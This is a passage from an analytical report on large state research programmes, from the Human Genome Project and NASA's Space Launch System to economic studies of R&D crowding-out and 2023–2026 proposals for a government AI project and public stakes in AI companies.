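The project was fairly painless to close because of how it was organised. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy ran it together, and the NIH funded centres at several universities through five-year grants. When the grants ended, the scientists could compete for others. Mohsin adds that spreading the work among institutions helped the project survive when its first director resigned in 1992.

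After the project closed, the NIH institute that had run most of it started follow-on programmes to map genetic differences between people and to catalogue what each part of the genome does. The institute's budget rose from about $460 million in 2003 to about $660 million in 2023, but after inflation it fell by more than a tenth. That looks more like a useful institution with new work than a self-sustaining budget.

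A project can end on time even if it fails. According to Mohsin, Europe's Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after ten years and €1 billion without achieving its goal of simulating an entire human brain. Its sponsors kept to the term they had set.

#### Money for ethics

In 1988 James Watson, the first head of the NIH's genome office, announced that part of its budget would go to studying the ethical and social effects of the research. This was a *reserved share*, a fixed part of a budget that may be spent only on a stated purpose. The NIH began with about 3% and soon moved to 5%, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. The Energy Department set aside about 3%. Between 3% and 5% of the $2.7 billion total is about $80 million to $135 million, far more than any government had spent on such questions before.

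Most of the money went to university researchers, who studied privacy, consent, genetic testing, and discrimination by insurers and employers. Some of it paid for teaching materials and training for doctors and judges.

The clearest practical result concerned cystic fibrosis. Scientists found the gene for the disease in 1989, and laboratories could soon test healthy people for whether they might pass it on. Nobody knew whether to offer the test to everyone. From 1991 the reserved share paid for a group of trials, which found little interest among people who were not expecting or planning a child. In 1997 a panel convened by the NIH recommended offering the test to couples expecting or planning a child and to people with a family history of the disease, but not to the whole population.

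The programme's effect on the law is harder to judge. In 1993 a task force it had set up recommended that health insurers not use genetic information to deny people cover. Congress restricted the practice in 1996 and passed a much broader law in 2008, which also applied to employers but not to life insurance. The research gave legislators evidence and expert witnesses. But patients' groups and genome scientists also lobbied for the 2008 law, the scientists partly because they feared people would otherwise refuse to take part in studies.

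Critics said that the programme produced papers instead of decisions. In 1992 a House committee complained that the programme had no reliable way of turning research into policy, and recommended an independent body. The programme's working group of outside advisers depended on the genome agencies for money and staff. Its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 in a dispute over its independence and budget, and the agencies dissolved the group soon afterwards. By her account, Watson had once said that he wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. He may have been joking, and he had defended the programme's funding when other scientists called it a waste.

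Two of the project's own decisions support the critics. In 1991 the NIH applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments whose function nobody knew. The NIH's director and lawyers made that decision over Watson's objections, and nobody paid from the reserved share could stop it.

The other decision concerned whose DNA the project read. In 1996 the agencies told their centres to use new, anonymous donors who had given proper consent, which was an improvement. The consent form told donors to expect that no one person would supply more than about a tenth of the sequence, but more than 70% came from one man in Buffalo, New York. The project was racing a private company, Celera, at the time, and his sample had produced an unusually good set of DNA fragments.

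The reserved share protected the spending. It grew with the project's budget, outlasted Watson and still exists at the institute. It funded the training of a generation of specialists who would probably not have entered the field otherwise. However, it gave them no right to see a proposed decision before officials made it, or to receive an answer when they objected.

### The Space Launch System

NASA's current Moon rocket began much as James Kurth's follow-on imperative predicts. In early 2010, with the space shuttle about to retire, President Obama proposed cancelling Constellation, President George W. Bush's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. A Senate committee objected, warning in *Senate Report 111-278* that a gap of perhaps five years before NASA had a new rocket would scatter skilled workers and disrupt the industrial base.

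The authorisation act that the U.S. Congress passed that autumn used Kurth's word in a section heading, "Space Launch System as follow-on launch vehicle to the Space Shuttle". Another section required NASA to use the workforce and equipment, and as far as possible the contracts, from the shuttle and Constellation. The Space Launch System (SLS) therefore uses shuttle engines and a longer version of the shuttle's solid boosters. Boeing builds its main stage in New Orleans, where it built the first stage of the Saturn V. Lockheed Martin kept its Constellation contract for the crew capsule, Orion.

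Reusing proven parts was also supposed to save time and money. The act called for a working capsule by the end of 2016, but the rocket and capsule first flew together in November 2022, without a crew. By then the engines had become an expensive choice, because they were designed to fly many times and SLS throws away four on each launch.

#### What a launch costs

In 2021 NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, projected that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion. CBS News broke this down into about $2.2 billion for the rocket, $1 billion for the capsule, $300 million for the capsule's European-built service module and $568 million for ground systems. The rocket accounts for just over half of the total, though critics often quote the whole $4.1 billion as its price. The figure also excludes development. George Scott, then NASA's acting inspector general,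 later told Congress that a launch would cost at least $4.2 billion, on top of the $42 billion already spent on developing the rocket, the capsule and their ground systems.

Much of this cost is fixed, as it was for the shuttle. Jared Isaacman, the technology entrepreneur who now runs NASA, wants to lower the cost of each flight by launching more often. He told Space.com in *'I think we will prevail'* that one launch a year was the minimum and "isn't great, either".

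Artemis, NASA's wider programme to return to the Moon, has had steadier funding than progress. Dreier calculates that NASA has spent an average of about $6 billion a year on it, after inflation. For most of that time the amount barely changed from year to year, even when engineers ran into problems. Apollo's funding, by contrast, rose and fell with the work. A flat budget can keep a workforce together, but it leaves little extra money for solving a hard problem early.

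#### The attempt to end it

In May 2025 the White House proposed retiring the SLS rocket and Orion capsule after three flights. The budget summary, quoted by the reporter Joey Roulette, called them "grossly expensive and delayed" and put the rocket's development 140% over budget. The administration still planned to spend billions on transport to the Moon, but with different vehicles. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) shows $4.9 billion in fiscal 2026 for the budget line that pays for the rocket and capsule, slightly more than in 2024. The line would have fallen to $3.1 billion in 2029, then risen to $3.6 billion in 2030.

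Artemis has suppliers in all 50 states. Pashankar (2026), in *Boeing's moon rocket faces uncertain future under Trump's NASA*, reports that lobbyists for Boeing, Lockheed Martin and others focused on two Texas Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Brian Babin, whose constituents held many of the jobs. By July Cruz had led a successful effort to restore about $6.7 billion. This included $4.1 billion for the SLS rocket, at $1.025 billion a year from fiscal 2026 to 2029, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report*. The SLS money was in addition to the rocket's annual appropriation.

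The positions of Texas's legislators help to explain why the state lost the collider but saved SLS. In 1993 its two senators were in the minority and at odds with the president. In 2025 Cruz chaired the committee that wrote the NASA section of a reconciliation bill the president badly wanted. Suppliers in the other 49 states gave their members of Congress a reason to go along with him, but those suppliers mattered less than his place in the negotiations.

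#### Cancelled upgrades and a working rocket

The same contractors could not save every part of the programme. *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* notes that Isaacman cancelled plans for a more powerful SLS in February 2026, although the 2010 act had required upgrades. He dropped a new upper stage, an adapter and a second launch tower, and in March he paused a planned station in lunar orbit.

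The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Interim Memorandum, NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) examined four of the contracts, including one for a module of the lunar station. Their combined value had grown from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. The launch tower contract alone had grown from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion. Bechtel had underestimated the work, and NASA paid for the mistake because the contract was cost-plus. Auditors had earlier questioned nearly $6 million in performance fees that Bechtel received anyway.

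The module for the lunar station shows how a promised date can distort engineering. NASA signed a contract aiming for launch in November 2024, although several analyses put the chance of meeting that date below 1%. Two years later, when the target was October 2025, an independent review board put the chance of meeting it at zero and warned that the unrealistic schedule might be causing poor engineering decisions. Similar schedule pressure preceded the shuttle accidents, but in this case the reviewers saw the problem early and the module had no crew aboard.

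There was now a strong argument for keeping SLS itself that did not apply to the cancelled parts: no other available rocket could send astronauts around the Moon. On 1 April 2026 it launched four of them on Artemis II, the first such flight since 1972. SpaceX and Blue Origin had yet to show that their rockets could reach the Moon. "I think we need to use what we have", Babin told reporters at the launch site, adding that he would welcome a commercial rocket once one existed.

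NASA had asked companies for alternatives in March. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *NASA отказалось от второй стартовой платформы SLS и меняет ракету ради запусков* (2026), Isaacman said that none of the replies offered a complete replacement ready by 2028 or 2029. He expected Orion to keep flying into the 2030s, possibly on other rockets. His assessment is credible because he has openly criticised the programme's cost and favours commercial suppliers. It justifies keeping SLS for the next few flights, but not the $23.8 billion that the NASA Office of Inspector General (2023) attributed to the rocket from 2012 to 2025, some of which might have paid for an alternative.

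Congress has slowed the replacement of SLS. House appropriators approved $2.6 billion for the rocket for fiscal 2027. In their report, they also forbid NASA to move money away from it until a commercial system has proved at least as capable as SLS and Orion together, according to The Planetary Society's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill*. That is a sensible precaution before a Moon landing, but a cheaper rocket that could do most of what SLS and Orion do would not qualify.

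The White House has also changed its position, and its fiscal 2027 request set no date for retiring SLS. According to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), the request included $1.495 billion for the rocket, 14% more than Congress had appropriated for 2026, in addition to the $1.025 billion from the 2025 law. The request would have cut NASA's science budget by 46%.

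As of the end of 2026, SLS is due to launch Artemis III in 2027 to test docking with commercial lunar landers in Earth orbit. It is then due to carry the crew for a landing attempt in 2028. On 23 November the White House asked for an extra $2 billion for Artemis in the next stopgap funding bill, partly to speed up work on SLS hardware (Smith, 2026, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*).

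## What economists measured about absorbed capacity, 1998 to 2026

When a government suddenly spends more on research, it may add to the country's capacity, or it may only hire people and buy equipment that others would have used. A rocket to replace the Space Launch System, for example, would have needed many of the same engineers. Training an engineer takes several years, while a legislature can move money within one. Economists have measured both effects, and the result depends largely on how fast the supply of specialists and equipment can grow.

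### Why supply matters

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when their pay rises by 1%. Suppose new government money raises a country's total spending on researchers' pay by 10%, while companies keep their own pay budgets fixed.

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Rise in number of researchers | Change in number companies can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
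| 0 | 10.0% | 0% | −9.1% |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | −7.6% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 6.6% | −3.1% |

If the supply elasticity of researchers is 0, the government can get them only by taking them from companies, while at an elasticity of 2 most of those it gains are new to the field.

In the short run, the supply of scientists and engineers responds little to pay. Noll points out that by the 1990s about 50% more American undergraduates wanted to major in science and engineering than universities had room for, so higher pay could not quickly produce more graduates. People also train for a field only if they expect its jobs to last. A student in 1950 had better reason to expect the Cold War to continue than a student in 2002 had to expect the same of the campaign against terrorism. This complicates the usual criticism of self-sustaining budgets, because a programme that looks permanent probably attracts more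 new people than one that might close in three years.

### Higher pay for the same people

Using the Current Population Survey, a regular US government household survey, Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' and engineers' pay. The rises were largest for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on his research, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get these rises. A general boom in engineering would probably have raised their pay too.

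Most research spending goes to salaries. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30–50% too high because they count higher pay as more research. He also argued that the government displaces private research directly, since a computer maker with no federal contract must still pay more for electrical engineers when the Pentagon wants them.

Goolsbee measured pay and inferred the loss of private research from it. His results provide little evidence about whether higher pay brought more people into these fields ten years later.

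### More private research

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that companies do more research when the government pays for more, the opposite of what would happen if displacement were the main effect. They studied industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France. Governments may favour industries that were about to expand anyway, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so they used changes in each industry's predicted defence research funding. A country's defence research budget depends heavily on its military situation, and some industries, such as aerospace, regularly get a larger share of it than others.

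On average, a 10% increase in government-financed research led an industry or firm to spend 5–6% more of its own money on research. The dollar amount depends on how much each side was already spending. If the government funds $1 billion of an industry's research and companies fund $4 billion, another $100 million of public money leads companies to spend $200–240 million more. If each funds $1 billion, companies spend only $50–60 million more.

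Some of the extra private spending may have gone on the higher pay that Goolsbee described. But Moretti and colleagues also found productivity gains, which higher pay alone would not produce. The size of the effect on private research is uncertain. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) reports a study by Pallante, Russo and Roventini of US states from 1968 to 2017, in which 10% more military research money brought only about 1.1–1.4% more private research.

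### Boston after the war

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, followed public money for much longer. They collected records of 2,254 contracts from the OSRD, Vannevar Bush's wartime research office, and of the resulting patents. They sorted US patents from 1930 to 1970 into clusters by county and technology, and calculated the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that the office had funded. The office chose projects mainly for their immediate military use, so it was not simply picking places with good commercial prospects.

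More and less heavily funded clusters had followed the same trend before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD money. The best-known case is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Radiation Laboratory developed radar. The county's communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and fell back afterwards, but by 1965 they were more than ten times their pre-war level.

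Gross and Sampat traced most of this growth to companies that had not been wartime contractors. These companies expanded, moved in or started up in the clusters, presumably because the clusters now had experienced engineers, suppliers and laboratories. The growth did not come from patents that built directly on wartime inventions, and it was about as strong in clusters that received little government money after the war.

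Some of the growth was displacement. Clusters with only a little wartime money did worse after the war than those with none, which suggests inventive work moved to the heavily funded places. But American patenting grew over 50% more than British and French patenting in the fields the office had funded most, so the country as a whole probably gained.

The growth happened almost entirely in the 5% of counties that had patented most before the war. This supports Senator Harley Kilgore's wartime complaint that the money was going to big companies and a few universities. Gross and Sampat doubt that the results apply directly to today's research system, which is larger and more international.

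### The Moon programme's contractors

NASA's contractors had about twelve times as many people working for the agency in 1965 as in 1960, according to the draft by Kantor and Whalley (2023). Universities could not have trained that many people in five years, so most must have left other jobs or already worked for the contractors.

*Moonshot*, the published version (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), tests whether this spending made local manufacturing grow. NASA chose companies that were already good at the work, and these might have grown anyway. To measure suitability independently of NASA's choices, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the skills spaceflight required. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had those skills, and compared these industries with others in large urban counties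 from 1947 to 1992.

*Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the article, reports that employment, output and capital grew by about 35–50% in the favoured industries. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties, and there was little sign that the companies became more productive. Each dollar of spending produced about $0.30 of extra output.

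The study leaves out NASA's own centres, university research, benefits outside manufacturing and benefits to other countries. Whalley also says people should judge the programme mainly by how much they value a Moon landing. That is fair, since economic growth was never Kennedy's main reason for the programme.

### The whole country, fifteen years later

Comparisons between places cannot detect a benefit that reaches every place equally. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore studied the United States as a whole. They identified 257 large changes in research appropriations at five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019, and read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find the reason for each. They excluded 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as stimulus spending in a recession, because the recession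 itself might affect productivity. They traced what followed the remaining changes for up to 15 years.

More money for civilian research had no visible effect on business productivity for several years. After eight to fifteen years, an increase large enough to raise the stock of government-funded research by 1% had raised productivity by about 0.2%. Some of this gain came from roads, schools and other public works that expanded at the same time. After accounting for these, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that 1% more civilian research capital (the value of past research after depreciation) raises output by about 0.06%. Since this capital averaged 3.9% of GDP, each extra dollar of research capital added very roughly $1.50 a year to output (0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.5). Their own estimates of the return range from 140% to 210%. With returns this high, the country could gain even if a large share of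 the money went on higher pay.

The estimates show no lasting gain from defence research, but they are too imprecise to rule one out. One possible reason is that secrecy limits how far military knowledge spreads. Another is that more of the defence money goes to developing products than to basic research.

This seems to contradict the productivity gains that Moretti and colleagues found, but timing explains some of the difference. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found higher productivity between about two and eight years after an increase in defence research funding. Private research capital rose by up to 85 cents for each extra dollar of defence research capital, peaking after about five years, then fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. Private research capital never rose by more than 20 cents per dollar after an increase in civilian research funding.

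The results for NASA are harder to reconcile. Changes in its appropriations alone were followed by a national productivity gain of about 0.2%, but Kantor and Whalley found almost no gain among its contractors. The benefits may have come through universities and NASA's own laboratories, or spread so evenly that a comparison of counties missed them. But NASA's budget had only a few very large changes, mostly in the 1960s, when productivity was growing fast for many reasons, so Kantor and Whalley's study is better evidence of how the contracts affected manufacturers. The national estimate for civilian research as a whole is more reliable, because it hardly changes when Fieldhouse and Mertens exclude NASA.

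### Who gains an interest in the money

The same spending can cause both the higher pay that Goolsbee found and the later growth in research. At first the number of trained people hardly changes, so pay rises. Companies may still spend more on their own research, because they want the next contract or can use what they learned from the last one. Later, more people finish their training.

Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the timing of this sequence after an increase in civilian research money. The number of researchers rises by up to 0.5% between about three and eight years later. New doctorates in science and engineering increase clearly only after seven or eight years, so most of the first extra researchers must already have been trained. The rise in doctorates peaks at more than 1% after about ten years. By then the government research spending that attracted these students is already declining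 from its peak, and it soon falls below where it would have been without the original increase.

These graduates have a strong reason to want the funding to continue, and so do experienced researchers whose pay has risen because their skills are scarce. The same is true of the manufacturers that NASA's contracts made larger but not noticeably more productive, since they had no new advantage in winning other customers.

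The wartime contracts show how an interest in funding can outlast the agency that created it. Gross and Sampat found that government-funded patents rose in the OSRD's clusters after it closed, and that military money accounted for all of the increase. The Pentagon may have funded those clusters only because the best engineers were there. Apollo's large workforce was not enough to save the programme. None of the five studies measured lobbying or votes.

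### Chips, memory, power and researchers

A government that wanted to build frontier AI in 2026 would need several inputs whose supply grows slowly.

Memory is among the scarcest inputs for AI. AI processors need a special fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In December 2025, as demand from data centres surged, Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to better supply its larger customers. This displaced people who build or upgrade their own computers, who lost a supplier. Manufacturers can build more factories, but that takes years, and past memory booms have ended with too many factories and collapsing prices.

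The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Joining processors to memory in a single package requires separate production lines, which have also been a bottleneck.

A lack of electricity can delay a project even when the chips have arrived. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Developers can often build a data centre faster than they can get a grid connection, large transformers or gas turbines.

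Many people can now work on AI, but few have trained a frontier model, because only a handful of companies build them. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join. This is an extreme case of the effect Goolsbee described, though with private money.

A state programme that bought these inputs quickly would therefore take most of them from other users at first. It could outbid them or use legal priority, as the bomb project did with its wartime ratings. Priority would hold prices down, but other users would still go without. Users with fixed budgets would be in the position of the companies in the table above. A university group studying AI safety, for example, would lose staff or computing time unless its grant grew as fast as prices.

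Over several years, large government orders could persuade manufacturers to build more factories and power equipment, but only if the manufacturers believed they could depend on the orders. Companies that expanded to fill the orders would then want them to continue.

### Where the estimates may not carry over

Goolsbee's argument is based on the fact that most research spending goes to salaries. Frontier AI companies spend more on computing than on salaries, so a sudden increase in public money would put more pressure on hardware supply than it did in the fields he studied.

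The government was the dominant customer for radar and spacecraft, but private companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres. Applying the percentages from the earlier studies to such a market gives absurd results. If a government spent $10 billion on AI research and companies spent $400 billion, the estimate from Moretti and colleagues would imply that another $1 billion of public money brings in $20–24 billion of private money. Companies already spending that much have their own reasons, and a small government programme would probably change their plans very little.

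Lasting regional benefits like those around Boston may also be smaller. Much of the money would go to chip and memory makers in Asia, and the chips would be outdated within a few years, although power lines and buildings would last longer. If the programme kept its methods secret, as a military one probably would, its results would spread less easily than those of the civilian research for which Fieldhouse and Mertens found high returns.

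AI models now do part of the research at the companies that build them, and a company can run more copies of a model much sooner than a university can train a scientist. If models take over more of this work, the shortage of experienced researchers could ease within a few years. But every copy needs chips, memory and electricity, so shortages of those would then limit research even more than they do now.

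## Proposals for a state AI project, 2023 to 2026

Private companies built the leading AI models of 2026, mostly with investors' money. Since 2023, researchers, officials and politicians have proposed that a government pay for such models, direct their development or own part of the companies. Only some of these proposals would create a research budget that could outlast its purpose.

### From a shared laboratory to a race

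In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth suggested in the Financial Times that governments confine the most ambitious AI research to one highly secure facility and outlaw it everywhere else. That October Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium of countries that would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI. Both proposals were meant to stop companies from racing each other. Such plans are often called a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) cites versions from as early as 2019. Belfield also points out that the comparison is imperfect, because rival countries can share CERN's physics, which has little military use, but would find it much harder to share frontier AI.

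By June 2024 the best-known argument for a state project was that the United States had to win a race with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that officials in Washington would become frightened "somewhere around 26/27" and that the national security agencies would then get heavily involved. He expected them to work through the AI companies, much as the Pentagon works through Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

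So far he has been half right. Axios (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department had imposed sweeping export controls on Anthropic and that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. But the government has not started a project to build frontier models itself.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it its top recommendation that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) (quoted in Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). AGI means roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The details of the proposal were closer to ordinary defence contracting than the name suggests. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the goods they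 needed to get the Pentagon's highest priority rating, similar to the one the Manhattan Project had.

Some of the researchers most worried about AI have studied a national project in order to argue against it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide. They think this would let one authority impose safeguards on all the work and leave fewer people able to misuse the models. But they rate the risks of war, losing control of the AI and permanent authoritarian rule as high, and prefer an internationally agreed halt. Other researchers have designed safeguards in case a project goes ahead anyway, as in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

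### Who would run a project, and who would pay

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year studying how a national project might operate and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They conclude that if one department were in charge, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which knows about supercomputers, power supply and guarding nuclear secrets. But most of the energy and security specialists they spoke to, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to general supervision and to close monitoring of security, the methods for controlling the AI, and who may give it orders. AI companies would build the AI. The department could sponsor a group of contractor-run research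 centres, with the same legal form as Los Alamos, to oversee the companies.

They also doubted that the government could pay for everything. The largest technology companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of Congress's annual discretionary appropriations, and a secure project would cost significantly more. Under their plan, private investors would keep paying for more capable models and would receive the profits from any that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

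Harris and Harris want this public money to be "no-year" funding, which stays available until the agency spends it, so that a stopgap spending bill could not freeze the project. They admit that Congress dislikes such funding because it reduces lawmakers' power over the agency. Under their plan, Congress could refuse new money for the people checking the models but not for the people building them.

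### Public shares in AI companies

In 2026 the debate turned to ownership. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months, and that in April he outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more radical bill, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call (2026).

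Under the bill described in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, a commission of seven presidential nominees would vote the public's shares and could block company decisions. At valuations at the time, a 5% dividend from the fund would pay every American about $1,000 a year. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and it had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

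President Trump also liked the idea of the government owning shares in AI companies, though not of it taking half. On 5 June he said that it might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In July Altman was suggesting that each leading company give the government 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. In a later interview with Time magazine, Trump firmly rejected nationalising the leading AI companies but said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

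David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, objected that nationalisation would speed up a merger of corporate and government power already under way. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes public ownership as another example of the demands for political control that arise whenever a powerful technology appears. The journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) supports nationalisation, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

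### Four arrangements

These proposals describe four different relationships between the state and the companies.

| Arrangement | Who pays to build the models | Who directs the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Taxpayers | Government, or several governments | The 2023 consortium plan |
| Consolidation of private companies | Investors, taxpayers or both | Government supervisors of one combined project | Harris and Harris |
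| Public equity | Investors | Company managers, with the state as a shareholder | Sanders, Altman |
| Contracts with existing companies | Taxpayers, for the work they order | Company managers, to the government's specifications | US-China Commission |

Public equity would not create a state-funded project, because the government would receive shares without paying for research. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a separate bill in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve models rather than build them.

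Shares could still change how officials treat the industry. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. This would be a new reason for a government to continue a programme. NASA's contractors wanted Apollo to continue, but the Treasury had no shares in them that could lose value if the programme stopped.

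### Why full state control is unlikely

Belfield argued in 2024 that a fully state-run project, or the nationalisation of the AI companies, was very unlikely. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke strong legal and political opposition. He also thought that the US government had neither the ability nor the inclination to run something so large, because the era of big nationalisations was over. The Defense Production Act, the government's most likely legal tool, mainly lets it require companies to fill its orders first.

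Belfield preferred a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter aircraft. He thought a purely national project would be the most secure option, but also the most likely to alarm rivals and the easiest for a government to misuse. He acknowledged the F-35's notorious delays and overruns. The programme's suppliers are spread across most US states, which has helped to protect it in Congress.

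Belfield's argument about cost has become stronger since he wrote. If half the stock of these companies is worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates, buying all the stock would cost about $14 trillion, or roughly two years of federal spending. The Sanders bill avoids this cost by not paying for the stock, but its lack of support suggests that Belfield was also right about the politics.

He was wrong, or at least premature, to treat state ownership as a thing of the past. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, counted government stakes in about 20 private companies in June 2026. By December its count was 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia. The administration acquired its stakes without a vote in Congress. However, most of the roughly $10 billion committed by February had gone into a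 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, and owning such a stake takes much less ability than running a frontier AI laboratory.

Aschenbrenner would reply that a crisis could change all this within months, as the war did for the atomic bomb. By June 2026, Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, had spent six months warning other executives that the government would nationalise their companies. A crisis could remove the political obstacles, but it would not give officials the skills to train a model. The government can also control private companies without owning them, as the restrictions on Anthropic showed, so it has less reason to take on the cost of owning them. If a state project happens, contracts or a supervised partnership look much more likely than a government laboratory like Los Alamos.

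### What public money could build

In July 2025 Arden Berg and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated how large a model a national project could train. Applying the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, to the present American economy of about $30 trillion gives $122 billion a year. NASA's peak share, 0.8% for all its work and not only Apollo, gives $244 billion.

They measured the result in operations, the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs during training. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 22 billion operations a second for each dollar it costs, and they assumed that this improves by 30% a year. If a project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% of it going on hardware, its chips can perform

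0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.

A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho assumed the chips would work at 40% of full speed. They also assumed the project would use less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed. The run would then total about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

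Their second method started from chips instead of money. They projected Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed that one project took over most of the country's AI chips. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline estimate, 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, lies between the results of the two methods. It is about 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote.

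The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, compared with New York City's average of 5.7. Berg and Ho thought this was manageable because power companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027 and the government could give the project priority.

The two methods reach similar totals, but in the first the government buys chips with new money, while in the second it takes over chips that companies were going to buy anyway, at a cost of about $230 billion a year. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling the country's chips, with no other change, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing and bring progress forward by about a year, roughly half of the two years they expect from a full national project. That gain would come entirely from chips that all other users would lose.

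They assumed ample political support and no war over Taiwan. They also left out the price increases that a purchase of this size would probably cause. They warned that the schedule might be too fast, because engineers need time for smaller trial runs before each big increase. The schedule also depended on three years of spending by the end of 2027, so a government that started in 2027 could meet that date only by taking over chips that companies already own.

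### Private investment is already larger

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now spend several times as much as Berg and Ho's national project would. They spent over $210 billion on data centres and other capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the investment firm Apollo Global Management's estimate that $646 billion would be about 2% of American GDP. On that basis, the latest forecast is about 2.3% of GDP.

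| Spending | Peak or 2026 share of GDP | Amount per year at today's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb project | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo alone | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA in the 1960s | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | about 2.3% | $720–740 billion |

The comparison is rough because some of the companies' money pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad, while the historical figures include wages and running costs. But even if only half of the companies' spending went on AI in the United States, that half would still exceed NASA's peak share.

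TechRadar, citing Reuters, puts investment in AI since 2013 at nearly $1.6 trillion, compared with $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo after inflation. A government programme as large as the Manhattan Project would add only about a sixth to the four companies' annual spending.

### Reasons to expect a lasting budget

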